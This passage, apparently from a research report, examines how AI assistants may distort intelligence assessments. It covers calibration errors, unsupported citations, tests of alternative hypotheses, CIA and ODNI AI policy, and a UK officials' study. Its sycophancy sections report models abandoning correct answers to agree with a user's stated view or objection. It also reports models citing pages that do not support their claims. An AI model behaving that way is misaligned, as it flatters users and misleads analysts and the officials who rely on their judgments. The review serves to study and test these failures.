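Some of the calibration figures look faulty. Karkar and Chopra report that GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. This is impossible if each probability favours the answer that comes with it. A right answer would then cost at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the score could not exceed

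0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34

The models probably sometimes gave their confidence in "no" where the formula needed the probability of "yes". In the published examples, a "no" at 0.34 on whether a share index would pass a level that the model thought was out of reach gives the probability of "yes", while the "no" at 0.85 on tariffs gives the confidence in "no". The same confusion could easily occur in an agency's software if a program copied "0.85" from a draft without checking which outcome it described.

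### Confident answers that change

Forecasts come with numbers, but people usually ask chatbots about the present and get answers in prose. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the British fact-checking charity's benchmark of AI chatbots, examines such answers. The charity's staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. They then marked the answers to 22 of those questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria included whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty and whether it gave materially the same answer over time.

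The chatbots answered many questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods circulating about the more sensitive subjects. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. A few answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

The missing caveats resemble the fault in the CIA's 2002 White Paper, where removing qualifications made each sentence cleaner. A chatbot that gives only the rule for England may be accurate about England, but it doesn't warn a reader in Scotland that the rule might not apply there. Under ICD 203, the answer should state the location it assumes and the date of its information.

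Changing answers also create a problem for agencies. If an analyst asks a question on Sunday and her manager checks the answer on Monday, they may get two equally confident versions, neither of which refers to the other. The change can be an improvement, as the report's title implies, but analysts have to explain how a new judgment differs from earlier ones, and a chatbot that starts afresh each day has no earlier judgment to compare.

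The benchmark's 22 questions about British public life are a small sample. A fact-checker can look up the answers, so the benchmark is better evidence about omitted caveats than about the calibration of forecasts.

### A sound number under confident prose

An assistant might give a well-calibrated 65% for the Torvia test but surround it with wording that suggests 95%. Few studies directly compare a model's prose with the number it gives for the same claim. Most research compares stated confidence with internal probabilities. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Mark Steyvers and Megan Peters, which concludes that stated confidence is less reliable than internal probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. They also cite a 2024 study by Sree Harsha Tanneru and colleagues, in which models nearly always stated confidence scores close to the maximum, whether or not their answers were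 right.

There is good reason to expect an assistant's wording to convey a different level of confidence from the numerical probability it gives. Forecasting tournaments score only the number, so a developer trying to improve a tournament score has no reason to change the accompanying prose. Preference tuning rewards the whole text, and the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested strongly favoured plain statements over hedged ones.

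The structure of an argument can also make a forecast seem more certain than it is. Suppose a forecast depends on five independent claims, all of which must be true, and the assistant is 90% sure of each. The forecast should be 0.9^5, or about 59%. An assistant that states each claim as fact will produce five confident sentences followed by a forecast of 59%. The forecast is correct, but a customer who remembers the sentences will think the event nearly certain.

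Forecasting systems with several stages can also present reasoning that does not match the final figure. Cassi's system collects forecasts from several models, and another model examines their reasoning before it gives the final figure. According to the Metaculus synthesis, 86% of the prize-winning bot makers in an autumn 2025 survey combined several forecasts, and some systems then adjust the result statistically. If nobody rewrites the text to fit the new number, such a system could show the customer reasoning from a single run that argues for 85% alongside a final figure of 70%.

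Researchers could measure the gap between the probability a writer intends and the one readers infer by deleting the number from a draft, asking readers what probability the writer had in mind, and comparing their answers with the deleted figure. Stastny and Lehner used a similar method on human analysts' reports, and Mandel found that the readers' answers closely tracked their own opinions. A draft about an invented country such as Torvia would largely avoid this problem, because readers would have few opinions about it beforehand.

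### Too much caution

Assistants' words can also be weaker than their numbers, as in Kejriwal's example of "likely" for 80%. A minister who would call up reserves at 70% might read "likely" as 65% and decide against it, although the assistant's estimate justified the call-up. The upward shift that Petridis and colleagues found for positive words has the same effect on a smaller scale.

Some hedging is plainly unnecessary. When Petridis and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 nano to explain its answers, it sometimes interpreted "impossible" as a 50% probability and gave the lack of further context as its reason. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school maths problems that they nearly always got right.

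Some other caution looks excessive but is sensible, because bots sometimes misread a question or rely on stale news. In the Metaculus survey, 38% of the prize-winning bot makers capped their bots' forecasts to keep them from getting too close to 0% or 100%, and those who did so tended to score better. If a bot is right 99% of the time when it reads the question correctly, but misreads one question in twenty and gets all of those wrong, it should claim only about 94% confidence. An analyst who sees 94% beside overwhelming evidence may think the assistant is too cautious, but the cap allows for the assistant's own mistakes.

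Chatbots seem less cautious in deciding whether to answer at all. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports on an Open Data Institute test in which they rarely admitted that they didn't know and tried to answer every query. The same assistant could therefore answer a question it should have declined and still word the answer too cautiously. An instruction to "be more cautious" might make the wording vaguer without making the assistant more willing to say that the evidence is insufficient.

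## Tests of sourcing, alternative hypotheses and deference to the analyst's view

An assistant that uses every probability word correctly can still break ICD 203's rules on sources, assumptions and alternatives. It can also slant a conclusion to suit its audience, starting with the analyst who typed the question.

McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, turned two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards into requirements for an AI tool. McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. It covers the standard on separating information, assumptions and judgments, and the standard on alternatives:

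| Requirement | What the tool has to do |
|---|---|
| Replicability | cite source documents, so that an analyst can check and recreate the finding |
| Fidelity | mark what comes directly from a record, for example with quotation marks |
| Restraint | report facts without adding labels that imply a meaning |
| Context | when it does interpret, separate this from the facts and give the basis for it |
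| Consistency | keep its assumptions coherent, but revise them when new information arrives |
| Format | keep information, assumptions and judgments apart whenever the prompt asks for this |
| Plausibility | offer judgments and alternatives that fit the evidence |
| Comparison | explain why an alternative is less persuasive than the main judgment |

In McMahon's example, a surveillance team reports that an espionage suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A tool that summarizes this as driving "evasively" has added an interpretation. It can suggest that the suspect was trying to shake off surveillance, but it should list the three facts separately and cite a source on what evasion looks like. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool has to change its conclusion.

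McMahon recommends an experiment with a simple AI tool and a sample set of documents but did not run one. To keep the test simple, the paper leaves out some of what the two standards call for, such as indicators and the effect of a wrong assumption. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence office still treats the problem as an open research question. The office notes that the same input can produce different outputs, which makes results hard to replicate. Researchers outside the agencies have tested several of these abilities separately, mostly on public material.

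### Do the sources support the claims?

AI research assistants search the web and write a report on what they find, with citations. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine research assistants and AI search engines in August 2025. They split each answer into statements and had GPT-5 judge whether each listed source supported each statement. This let them count the citations that pointed to a supporting source and the statements that no listed source supported.

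Of the questions, 168 were about public controversies. Venkit and colleagues called an answer to one of these one-sided if it did not include points both for and against. They called it overconfident if it was one-sided and also got the top score for confident wording. These are the results for five research assistants, with GPT-5's ordinary web search for comparison:

| System | Relevant statements without support | Accurate citations | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
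|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 13% | 79% | 55% | 15% |
| You.com research mode | 75% | 72% | 63% | 20% |
| Perplexity research mode | 98% | 58% | 63% | 6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90% | 62% | 95% | 0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54% | 50% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-5 web search | 59% | 31% | 70% | 16% |

Copilot's answers were nearly always one-sided but never overconfident, so a cautiously worded draft may still leave out the other side. Perplexity's ordinary search engine was one-sided in over 83% of its answers on controversies and used very confident wording more than 90% of the time.

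The overconfidence measure doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't compare the wording with the truth, and a balanced answer can't count as overconfident however certain it sounds. Some of the other figures also need care. GPT-5 was both the judge and the basis of the system that came out best, and its verdicts on whether a source supported a statement correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62). GPT-5 Deep Research scored exactly 87.5% on three different measures, which is an odd coincidence, and the paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40% instead of 50%.

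Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a similar gap in newer models. They had 14 models write cited reports and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. But the cited pages supported between 39% (GPT-5 Mini) and 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. A reader who clicks a citation and sees a real page on the right topic could easily assume that the claim is sound.

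When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They blame information overload, which would be a serious problem for an analyst with hundreds of reports on one country. Part of the drop may come from their counting method, which applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A model that wrote longer passages would therefore have had more claims marked as unsupported.

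Other audits give quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research assistant to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The audits used different questions, models and definitions, so there is no single error rate for AI citations.

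Automated audits can report citation errors that don't exist. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The re-audit traced every one of these "phantom" citations to a reference in the papers' source files. Software that reads PDFs can lose a space or misread a table, which can make a real reference look invented. An agency that scores its assistant's citations automatically should first check a sample by hand.

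### What a correct citation leaves out

Suppose an assistant drafts the sentence "Range staff at Keld have orders to prepare a launch" and cites the May report on Torvia. An auditor would count the citation as accurate because the report contains that claim. But the source only heard about the orders from an engineer. The draft omits this, so it fails ICD 203's standard on sources even though it satisfies McMahon's requirement of replicability. An assistant could likewise have accurately cited Curveball's false reports on mobile weapons laboratories.

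Citation audits also don't show whether several sources are independent. Suppose the odds that Torvia has ordered a launch start at 1 to 1, and a report of an order is twice as likely if the order exists as if it doesn't. Three independent reports raise the odds to 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. If all three reports repeat the same engineer's story, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. An audit would count three accurate citations in both cases.

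One of Venkit and colleagues' measures could penalize good corroboration. They calculate the smallest set of sources that covers every supported statement in an answer, and treat the rest as unnecessary. If two independent sources back the same claim and nothing else, one of them counts as unnecessary, although an analyst would want both.

These gaps matter less on the public web, where a reader can often judge a newspaper or a ministry by its name. A customer reading a numbered intelligence report usually has only the source descriptor to go on. Neither audit tested whether models copy such descriptors faithfully.

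### Can models think of other explanations?

Testing how a model handles alternative hypotheses requires cases in which the evidence is available but the model has not seen the answer. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 such cases drawn from research papers, company filings, engineers' accounts of computer failures, and official accident investigations.

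Each source document was written by someone who had already reached a conclusion, so the researchers used AI agents to remove that conclusion. For an accident, one agent kept the timeline, instrument readings, maintenance history and warnings. It left out the official cause, the recommendations and any statement that one thing had caused another. A second agent checked whether the text still revealed the conclusion and sent it back if it did. Experts then examined 60 cases from three of the six subjects and passed 92% of them.

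Some hints probably remain. Investigators who know why a pipe burst will include the pressure readings that explain it and leave out much of what turned out to be irrelevant. An analyst's files contain far more irrelevant material, and sometimes reports that an adversary planted.

Fifteen models read the cases and proposed hypotheses with supporting evidence. Another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared two submissions at a time, once in each order, on criteria such as grounding in the facts, insight, breadth and usefulness. Zhong and colleagues converted its verdicts into ratings with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models:

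| Competitor | Rating, all subjects | Rating, accident investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1654 | 1722 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1653 | 1668 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1631 | 1631 |
| Hypotheses taken from the original documents | 1591 | 1674 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1583 | 1634 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1394 | 1387 |
| Kimi K2.5 (lowest overall) | 1290 | 1289 |

The ranking seems fairly robust. Human experts made 1,500 comparisons in three of the subjects, and their overall ranking closely matched the judge's, although agreement was much weaker in biomedicine. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 66% of individual comparisons but chose the same top three. It ranked the hypotheses from the original documents seventh instead of fourth.

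The judge rated the models' hypotheses on how plausible and well argued they were, without checking them against what the investigators had found. A well-argued but wrong explanation could therefore be rated higher than the right one.

The benchmark also covers only part of the standard on alternatives. In 625 of the cases, all of them scientific, the models had to give a single hypothesis, so only the other 363 tested whether they could produce several. The models did not have to say how likely each hypothesis was. The researchers also asked for hypotheses explicitly, whereas an analyst may just ask for an assessment. The one-sided answers in Venkit and colleagues' audit suggest that assistants often leave out the other side when nobody asks for it.

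### Do structured techniques help?

Intelligence services teach structured techniques meant to stop analysts from settling on one explanation too early. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst writes the hypotheses along the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks how well each item fits each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In the Torvia case, the repaired launch pad and the fuel trucks are consistent with all three hypotheses: a test within six months, a delayed test and a bluff. The grid would show that the images do little to distinguish between them.

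Zhong and colleagues ran their models a second time with a library of 12 such techniques adapted from an intelligence textbook, including ACH. Nine models improved and six got worse. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58, while eight models' scores changed by less than 10 points.

The published ratings look better for the techniques when split by type of case. With the techniques, 11 of the 15 models had a higher average rating on financial, computer and accident cases, which allow several hypotheses, but 12 had a lower average on scientific cases, which call for one. Intelligence questions are more like the cases that allow several hypotheses. But the judge rewarded breadth in those cases, so the techniques may have produced fuller lists of hypotheses without making the best explanation more likely to be right. Zhong and colleagues also let the models choose which techniques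 to use, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ACH.

Some models used the techniques to work out several good explanations, then left most of them out of the final answer. An analyst who reads only that answer would not see the others.

The evidence that ACH helps people is weak. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a hypothesis-testing task. Analysts in the ACH group skipped some of the steps and were less likely to use relevant base rates (how common each possibility was to begin with). The technique had mixed effects on bias. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that, in the same experiment, the ACH group's probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent with one another. Making each analyst's probabilities add up properly and then averaging across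 analysts cut the typical error by 61%.

Martha Whitesmith tested the version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that the Cabinet Office teaches British analysts, and found that it did not significantly reduce confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) or the influence of the order in which information arrived. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants showed no bias with or without ACH, and they also failed to apply it properly.

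These experiments are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and people who skip steps do not provide a fair test of the full method. A model can fill in every cell of a large grid without skipping any. Using a model would not fix a weakness of the grid itself, which encourages users to treat each item of evidence separately. If three rows contain reports of the same engineer's story, the grid will make his claim look stronger than it is.

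An assistant could therefore produce a neat grid and meet the standard on alternatives without making its main judgment any more accurate. The alternatives could still be useful, because the customer can use them to prepare for other outcomes. A minister who knows that Torvia may merely delay its test will not stand down the reserves as soon as the six months are up.

### Giving way to the user

The best-known early study of sycophancy is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. They tested five assistants and found that a user could often change a correct answer by suggesting a wrong one, or just by replying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They partly blamed preference tuning, because raters and reward models sometimes favoured an agreeable answer over a correct one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites another 2023 experiment,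 in which Philippe Laban and colleagues asked ten models "are you sure?" and 46% of their answers changed.

A rate of changed answers is hard to interpret, because changing an answer is sometimes right. McMahon's consistency requirement is that the tool should keep its assumptions coherent and revise them when new information arrives. An assistant that never changed its answers would fail the second part. Some newer tests therefore separate changes for the worse from changes for the better. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), for example, counts how often a wrong opinion leads the assistant to abandon a right answer separately from how often a right opinion leads it to correct a wrong one.

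Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 tests on 11 commercial models. Each test replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line from the user and asked for the answer again. A matching test left the user's line out, because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. One set of questions asked whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. The table shows how much more often four of the models changed their verdict because of the user's line:

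| Model | User states the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38 points | 5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 points | 4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 points | 15 points |

A model's tendency to adopt a stated opinion barely predicted its tendency to give way to an objection. An agency that tested models only by asking "are you sure?" could choose GPT-5 mini without learning that it adopts whatever view an analyst states. Claude Opus 5 neither adopted stated opinions nor gave way to objections.

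The models deferred to a stated opinion far more often when they were unsure. Huang and Zhang measured uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly and seeing how evenly the verdicts split. The opinion's effect was about 40 points larger on questions with divided verdicts than on those where the model always gave the same verdict. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the most divided questions, although there were only ten of them. Much of an intelligence analyst's work concerns uncertain questions, so an average over mostly easy ones would understate the danger.

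Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could distinguish correcting an error from giving in to the user. Under most kinds of polite pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation, and when it did, it mostly reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched answers without recalculating, and when the user stated an opposing view, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. GPT-5 mini, the model most swayed by a stated opinion on the moral questions, barely changed its answers on arithmetic. A forecast is more like the moral questions in that the model can't settle it by recalculating.

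In the tests, nine of the 11 models did little or no reasoning before answering, so they may be firmer in ordinary use. The tests also applied only a single line of pressure, while an analyst might argue with an assistant for hours.

### Where the deference comes from

People rate agreeable answers more highly, and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that user ratings can make an assistant more sycophantic. But preference tuning is not the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of small open models from five families, including base models. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question, or sent it after the model had answered.

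Every base model already shifted towards a claim that came before the question, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. This makes sense for a program that predicts text, since an answer that someone has just named is more likely to come next. Later training kept the sources in roughly the same order and, in most families, widened the differences between them.

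When the user objected in conversation without offering a reason or another answer, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. If the user instead named a wrong answer, the later versions adopted it in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question.

Tülu 3 models gave way to a bare objection most often after training on example replies, and preference tuning then made this less common. In OLMo 2 models, it became more common at every stage, including preference tuning. Preference tuning can therefore reduce or increase deference, depending on the developer's data and methods.

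### The missile forecast with the analyst's view first

Suppose an analyst opens a conversation with "I think Torvia is bluffing" and then uploads the reports. Without that remark, the assistant would have reached the original assessment's estimates, including a 65% chance of a test within six months.

Yao and colleagues measure a claim's influence as a shift in log-odds, which they call a push. A push of k multiplies the odds of the named answer against the model's own answer by exp(k). If the analyst's remark changes the odds of a bluff against both other explanations in this way, the estimates become:

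| Push towards "bluff" | Test within six months | Delayed test | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65%, likely | 22%, unlikely | 13%, very unlikely |
| 1 | 53%, roughly even chance | 18%, very unlikely | 29%, unlikely |
| 2 | 36%, unlikely | 12%, very unlikely | 52%, roughly even chance |
| 4 | 8%, very unlikely | 3%, almost no chance | 89%, very likely |

In Yao and colleagues' base models, the push from the user's opinion was about 1 larger than the push from a neutral mention of the same answer. The difference was between 2 and 4 in the finished versions of three model families, while the Llama 3.1 models stayed near the level of their base. These were small models answering quiz questions, so the table illustrates the mechanism but does not predict what a leading assistant would do.

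With a push of 2, the draft would call a test "unlikely" when the evidence supports "likely". It could still cite every report correctly, describe the sources, state its assumptions and list the alternatives. An editor who checked it against ICD 203 would have no reason to suspect a problem unless they also saw the conversation that produced it.

Some movement towards the analyst's view may be justified. If she has watched Torvia's leaders for years, her opinion contains information that the reports don't. But if she formed it by reading the same reports, the assistant should stay at 65%, because moving would count that evidence twice. If it does move, she may treat the draft as a second opinion and become more confident that Torvia is bluffing, although neither of them has learned anything new.

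The wording of a question can have the same effect even when the analyst states no opinion. Venkit and colleagues asked questions about public controversies in a way that assumed an answer, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They describe GPT-5 Deep Research giving one-sided answers to both the "for" and "against" versions of the same question. If one analyst asks "Why would Torvia bluff?" and another asks "Why would Torvia test now?", they may get equally good, well-cited cases for a bluff and for a test.

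An agency could check for deference to the analyst's view by giving an assistant the same reports three times: once with no opinion, once with "I think Torvia is bluffing" and once with "I think Torvia will test". Any difference in the answers beyond normal variation between runs would be due to the stated opinion. A fourth run, with no opinion but a new report that the fuel trucks have left, would show whether the assistant still responds to evidence.

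## Reports from intelligence agencies that use AI assistants

Intelligence agencies already use AI assistants, but none has published a measure of how the assistants affect its classified assessments. The public evidence consists of speeches, a directive, one British study and essays by practitioners. These sources show what agencies plan and what worries their staff, but they can't show how often an assistant's draft overstates a judgment. Many of the speakers are also trying to speed up adoption.

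### What the CIA has disclosed

*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) describes managers who initially banned generative AI or restricted it to narrow tasks such as summarizing documents, partly because they doubted that it could add much to the work of expert analysts. The report comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank that favours rapid adoption and expected much more capable systems to transform the profession.

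By 2026 the CIA planned to use AI for much more than summaries. On 9 April its deputy director, Michael Ellis, told an SCSP event that analysts would get AI "coworkers". Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that these "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

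The CIA plans to use assistants to help draft key judgments, where wording has caused the most trouble. The "serious possibility" of 1951 and the unqualified claim about Iraqi weapons in 2002 both appeared in key judgments. Choosing between "likely" and "very likely" is part of the analysis, and an analyst who edits a draft starts from the assistant's choice.

Ellis also disclosed that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as the work of AI alone, whereas SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the organiser's summary of the event, calls it "AI-assisted". If an analyst reviewed the text, they could have corrected overconfident sentences. It is unclear whether ICD 203 applied to the report, because the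 directive governs only finished analysis and agencies also use "intelligence report" for information from a single source.

Ellis said analysts were already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. The article lists how much confidence should accompany machine-generated insights as one of the unsettled questions. ICD 203 partly answers this by basing analytic confidence on evidence and reasoning. If an assistant summarizes one second-hand report about Torvia, the summary doesn't improve the evidence, and it adds a risk that the assistant misread the report.

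The CIA's leaders have continued to press for faster adoption of technology. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct". He said that buying a new technology and assessing its security had often taken three years or more, and that the agency now aimed to complete most purchases within six months. He also insisted that good intelligence would always require human judgment. MeriTalk reports that in September Ellis called for a more technology-focused workforce.

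An agency can only correct errors it notices. It will notice quickly if a program crashes, but it could take years to notice that an assistant regularly writes "very likely" for events that have a 65% chance of happening, since most of the assistant's predictions would still come true.

Ellis also wants the CIA to use several suppliers so that no one company can constrain its work. Models differ greatly in how readily they adopt a user's view, so an analyst who has learned one assistant's tendencies may have to learn another's when the agency changes supplier.

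### The US directive on AI

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505), sets the rules for AI across US intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before President Biden left office. ODNI made a technical amendment after President Trump repealed an order on diversity in the federal workforce.

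The directive covers far more than analysis, but several of its rules would apply to an AI draft about Torvia:

| Rule in ICD 505 | What it means for the Torvia draft |
|---|---|
| Staff remain responsible for analysis derived from AI | the analyst answers for "will", even if the assistant wrote it |
| Staff can review, challenge, reject or replace AI findings when appropriate | she can change "will" back to "likely" |
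| When relevant, AI must enable staff to meet ICD 203 and ICD 206 | the tool must leave her able to explain the uncertainty and cite the sources |
| Agencies keep data traceable from input to output, as far as practicable | she can find the May report behind a sentence |
| Recipients learn when AI produced or substantially influenced data | the customer may see a watermark or other notice |

The third rule requires only that the AI *enable* staff to follow the standards, so an assistant that writes "will" by default could comply as long as the analyst can correct it. The analyst remains responsible for writing a sound assessment. That makes sense legally, but it relies on her noticing when "will" is too certain, and Sah and colleagues found that people were less inclined to check confident advisers.

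The rule on telling recipients also lets agencies withhold the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. The directive doesn't define "substantially influenced". An analyst might rewrite every sentence of a draft but keep the assistant's estimate of 65%, so the assistant would still have a large influence on the report even though little of its text remained. Even when a notice appears, it may not make readers more careful, as Cheng and colleagues' experiment with AI labels suggested.

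Free public tools are exempt from most of ICD 505 if the agencies have not modified them and staff use them on the same terms as everyone else. This exemption could cover an analyst's use of a free chatbot to ask about Torvia's public statements, but ODNI's risk management rules would still apply, and ICD 203 would still govern the finished assessment.

Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically and test them for unexpected changes in performance. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows why these tests are useful. But ICD 505 doesn't specify tests of calibration or of deference to the user, so an agency could test regularly and still miss problems with both. ODNI also lets agencies fine-tune their own models, mainly on the condition that they obtain and use the training data lawfully. ODNI doesn't stop analysts from rating answers to their own questions, the practice that worried Shapira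 and colleagues.

The notices could help researchers as well as customers. If ODNI recorded which finished products AI had influenced when it graded them, it could compare their scores for sourcing, uncertainty and alternatives with those of other products. It could publish the averages without revealing any secrets. The comparison could mislead, though, because analysts may use assistants mostly for routine subjects, where good scores are easier to get.

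### What British officials wanted to know

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how analysts should tell senior officials about uncertainty in intelligence derived from AI. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published the study. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, jointly commissioned it.

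Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues reviewed earlier research and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise, a simulated crisis that participants talk through, with 16 senior officials. The scenario was a threat to an election, and the officials received assessments that supposedly drew on a machine-learning classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), whose outputs the researchers had invented.

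The officials scrutinized the AI findings much more than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose workings nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources they could understand. They generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause. They thought an AI finding could justify further investigation but was not enough on its own for high-stakes action.

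The officials differed in how much technical detail they wanted. A minority asked how the system had performed in the past, how experts had evaluated it and how its developers had trained it. These more knowledgeable officials led the discussion, and others struggled to follow. One participant admitted to knowing "so little about AI" that they didn't feel confident enough to decide. The officials considered it essential to have an expert in the room and wanted expert briefings beforehand. Several also liked the idea of a formal scheme for approving models.

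The study's participants generally agreed that most final assessments need only a note that AI played a part, because the analyst has already allowed for its limitations. One interviewee thought a report had "gone wrong" if its reader needed any skill to interpret it. Another argument against more detail was that a full description of a tool might lead officials to give its findings too much weight and discard other sources.

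This caution contrasts with the experiments in which readers trusted assertive AI text too much. Those readers saw fluent answers, while the officials saw findings with an AI label and knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed their behaviour. No second group received the same findings from a human source, so the exercise can't measure how much of the scepticism was due to the AI label. It provides even less evidence about how officials would respond to a fluent paragraph that an assistant drafted and an analyst signed.

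The officials' attitudes may have changed since then, too. Hughes and colleagues expected them to ask for less assurance as they got used to AI in daily life. That would be reasonable if the systems had proved reliable, but familiarity alone doesn't make their forecasts more accurate.

### Reducing a model's errors to one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information about a model in stages before it reaches the customer. Analysts would start with details such as error rates and the origin of the training data. They would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help them choose the probability word and the statement of analytic confidence in the final assessment.

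Busy officials do need a simple summary, but accuracy can be a misleading basis for one. Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 social media accounts for signs that a foreign government runs them, and 100 of the accounts really are foreign-run. It catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-run accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other accounts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
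| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right about 9,495 accounts, so its accuracy is about 95%. But only 90 of the 585 flagged accounts, or about 15%, are foreign-run. An official told that a 95% accurate system has flagged an account will probably think the account is almost certainly foreign-run, when the correct ICD 203 term is "very unlikely". The analyst can work out the correct term from the detailed measures, but not from the accuracy figure alone.

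A single rating could also conflate likelihood and confidence, which ICD 203 treats separately. The 15% is a likelihood, and confidence in it depends on whether the classifier's error rates still hold for this election, with its new accounts and tactics.

The researchers also propose further technical detail on request, training for analysts and officials, optional briefings before important decisions, and a formal accreditation programme. They ask PHIA to standardize the language for AI-related caveats and decide when an assessment should mention AI.

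Their warning most relevant to preference tuning is that people's feedback on how well a model seems to perform could create a loop that reinforces what those people already believe. An assistant's speed could also reinforce an analyst's beliefs if the analyst stops looking once it returns the expected answer. Yet they also mention reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to assess outputs for fairness and neutrality. Both ideas about feedback could be right, because its effect depends on what the raters reward, but the study tested neither.

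One participant suggested that a future system could recommend intelligence to suit each customer's interests. This would save a minister time, and the obvious way for developers to measure its success would be by how much the minister reads. A system trained on that measure could learn to favour exciting reports. The WMD Commission saw a similar problem in the president's daily reports from before the Iraq war, which it thought were written to "sell" intelligence.

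### The debate in the CIA's journal

Intelligence officers and scholars have debated AI in *Studies in Intelligence*, a journal published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Contributors speak for themselves rather than for the agency. Most favour some use of AI but disagree about what it threatens.

*Emergent Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges AI's current limitations but is optimistic, finding enough early promise to call for concrete research and development as well as discussion.

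In June 2026 a researcher at the National Intelligence University warned in the journal that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. The researcher argued that an assistant influences how analysts frame a problem and which explanations they consider, as well as the wording. Junior analysts may learn less if they consult a model instead of a mentor, and teams may drift towards the most common interpretation. The researcher wants analysts to record which parts came from AI and what prompts they used, and agencies to keep audit logs and use several models.

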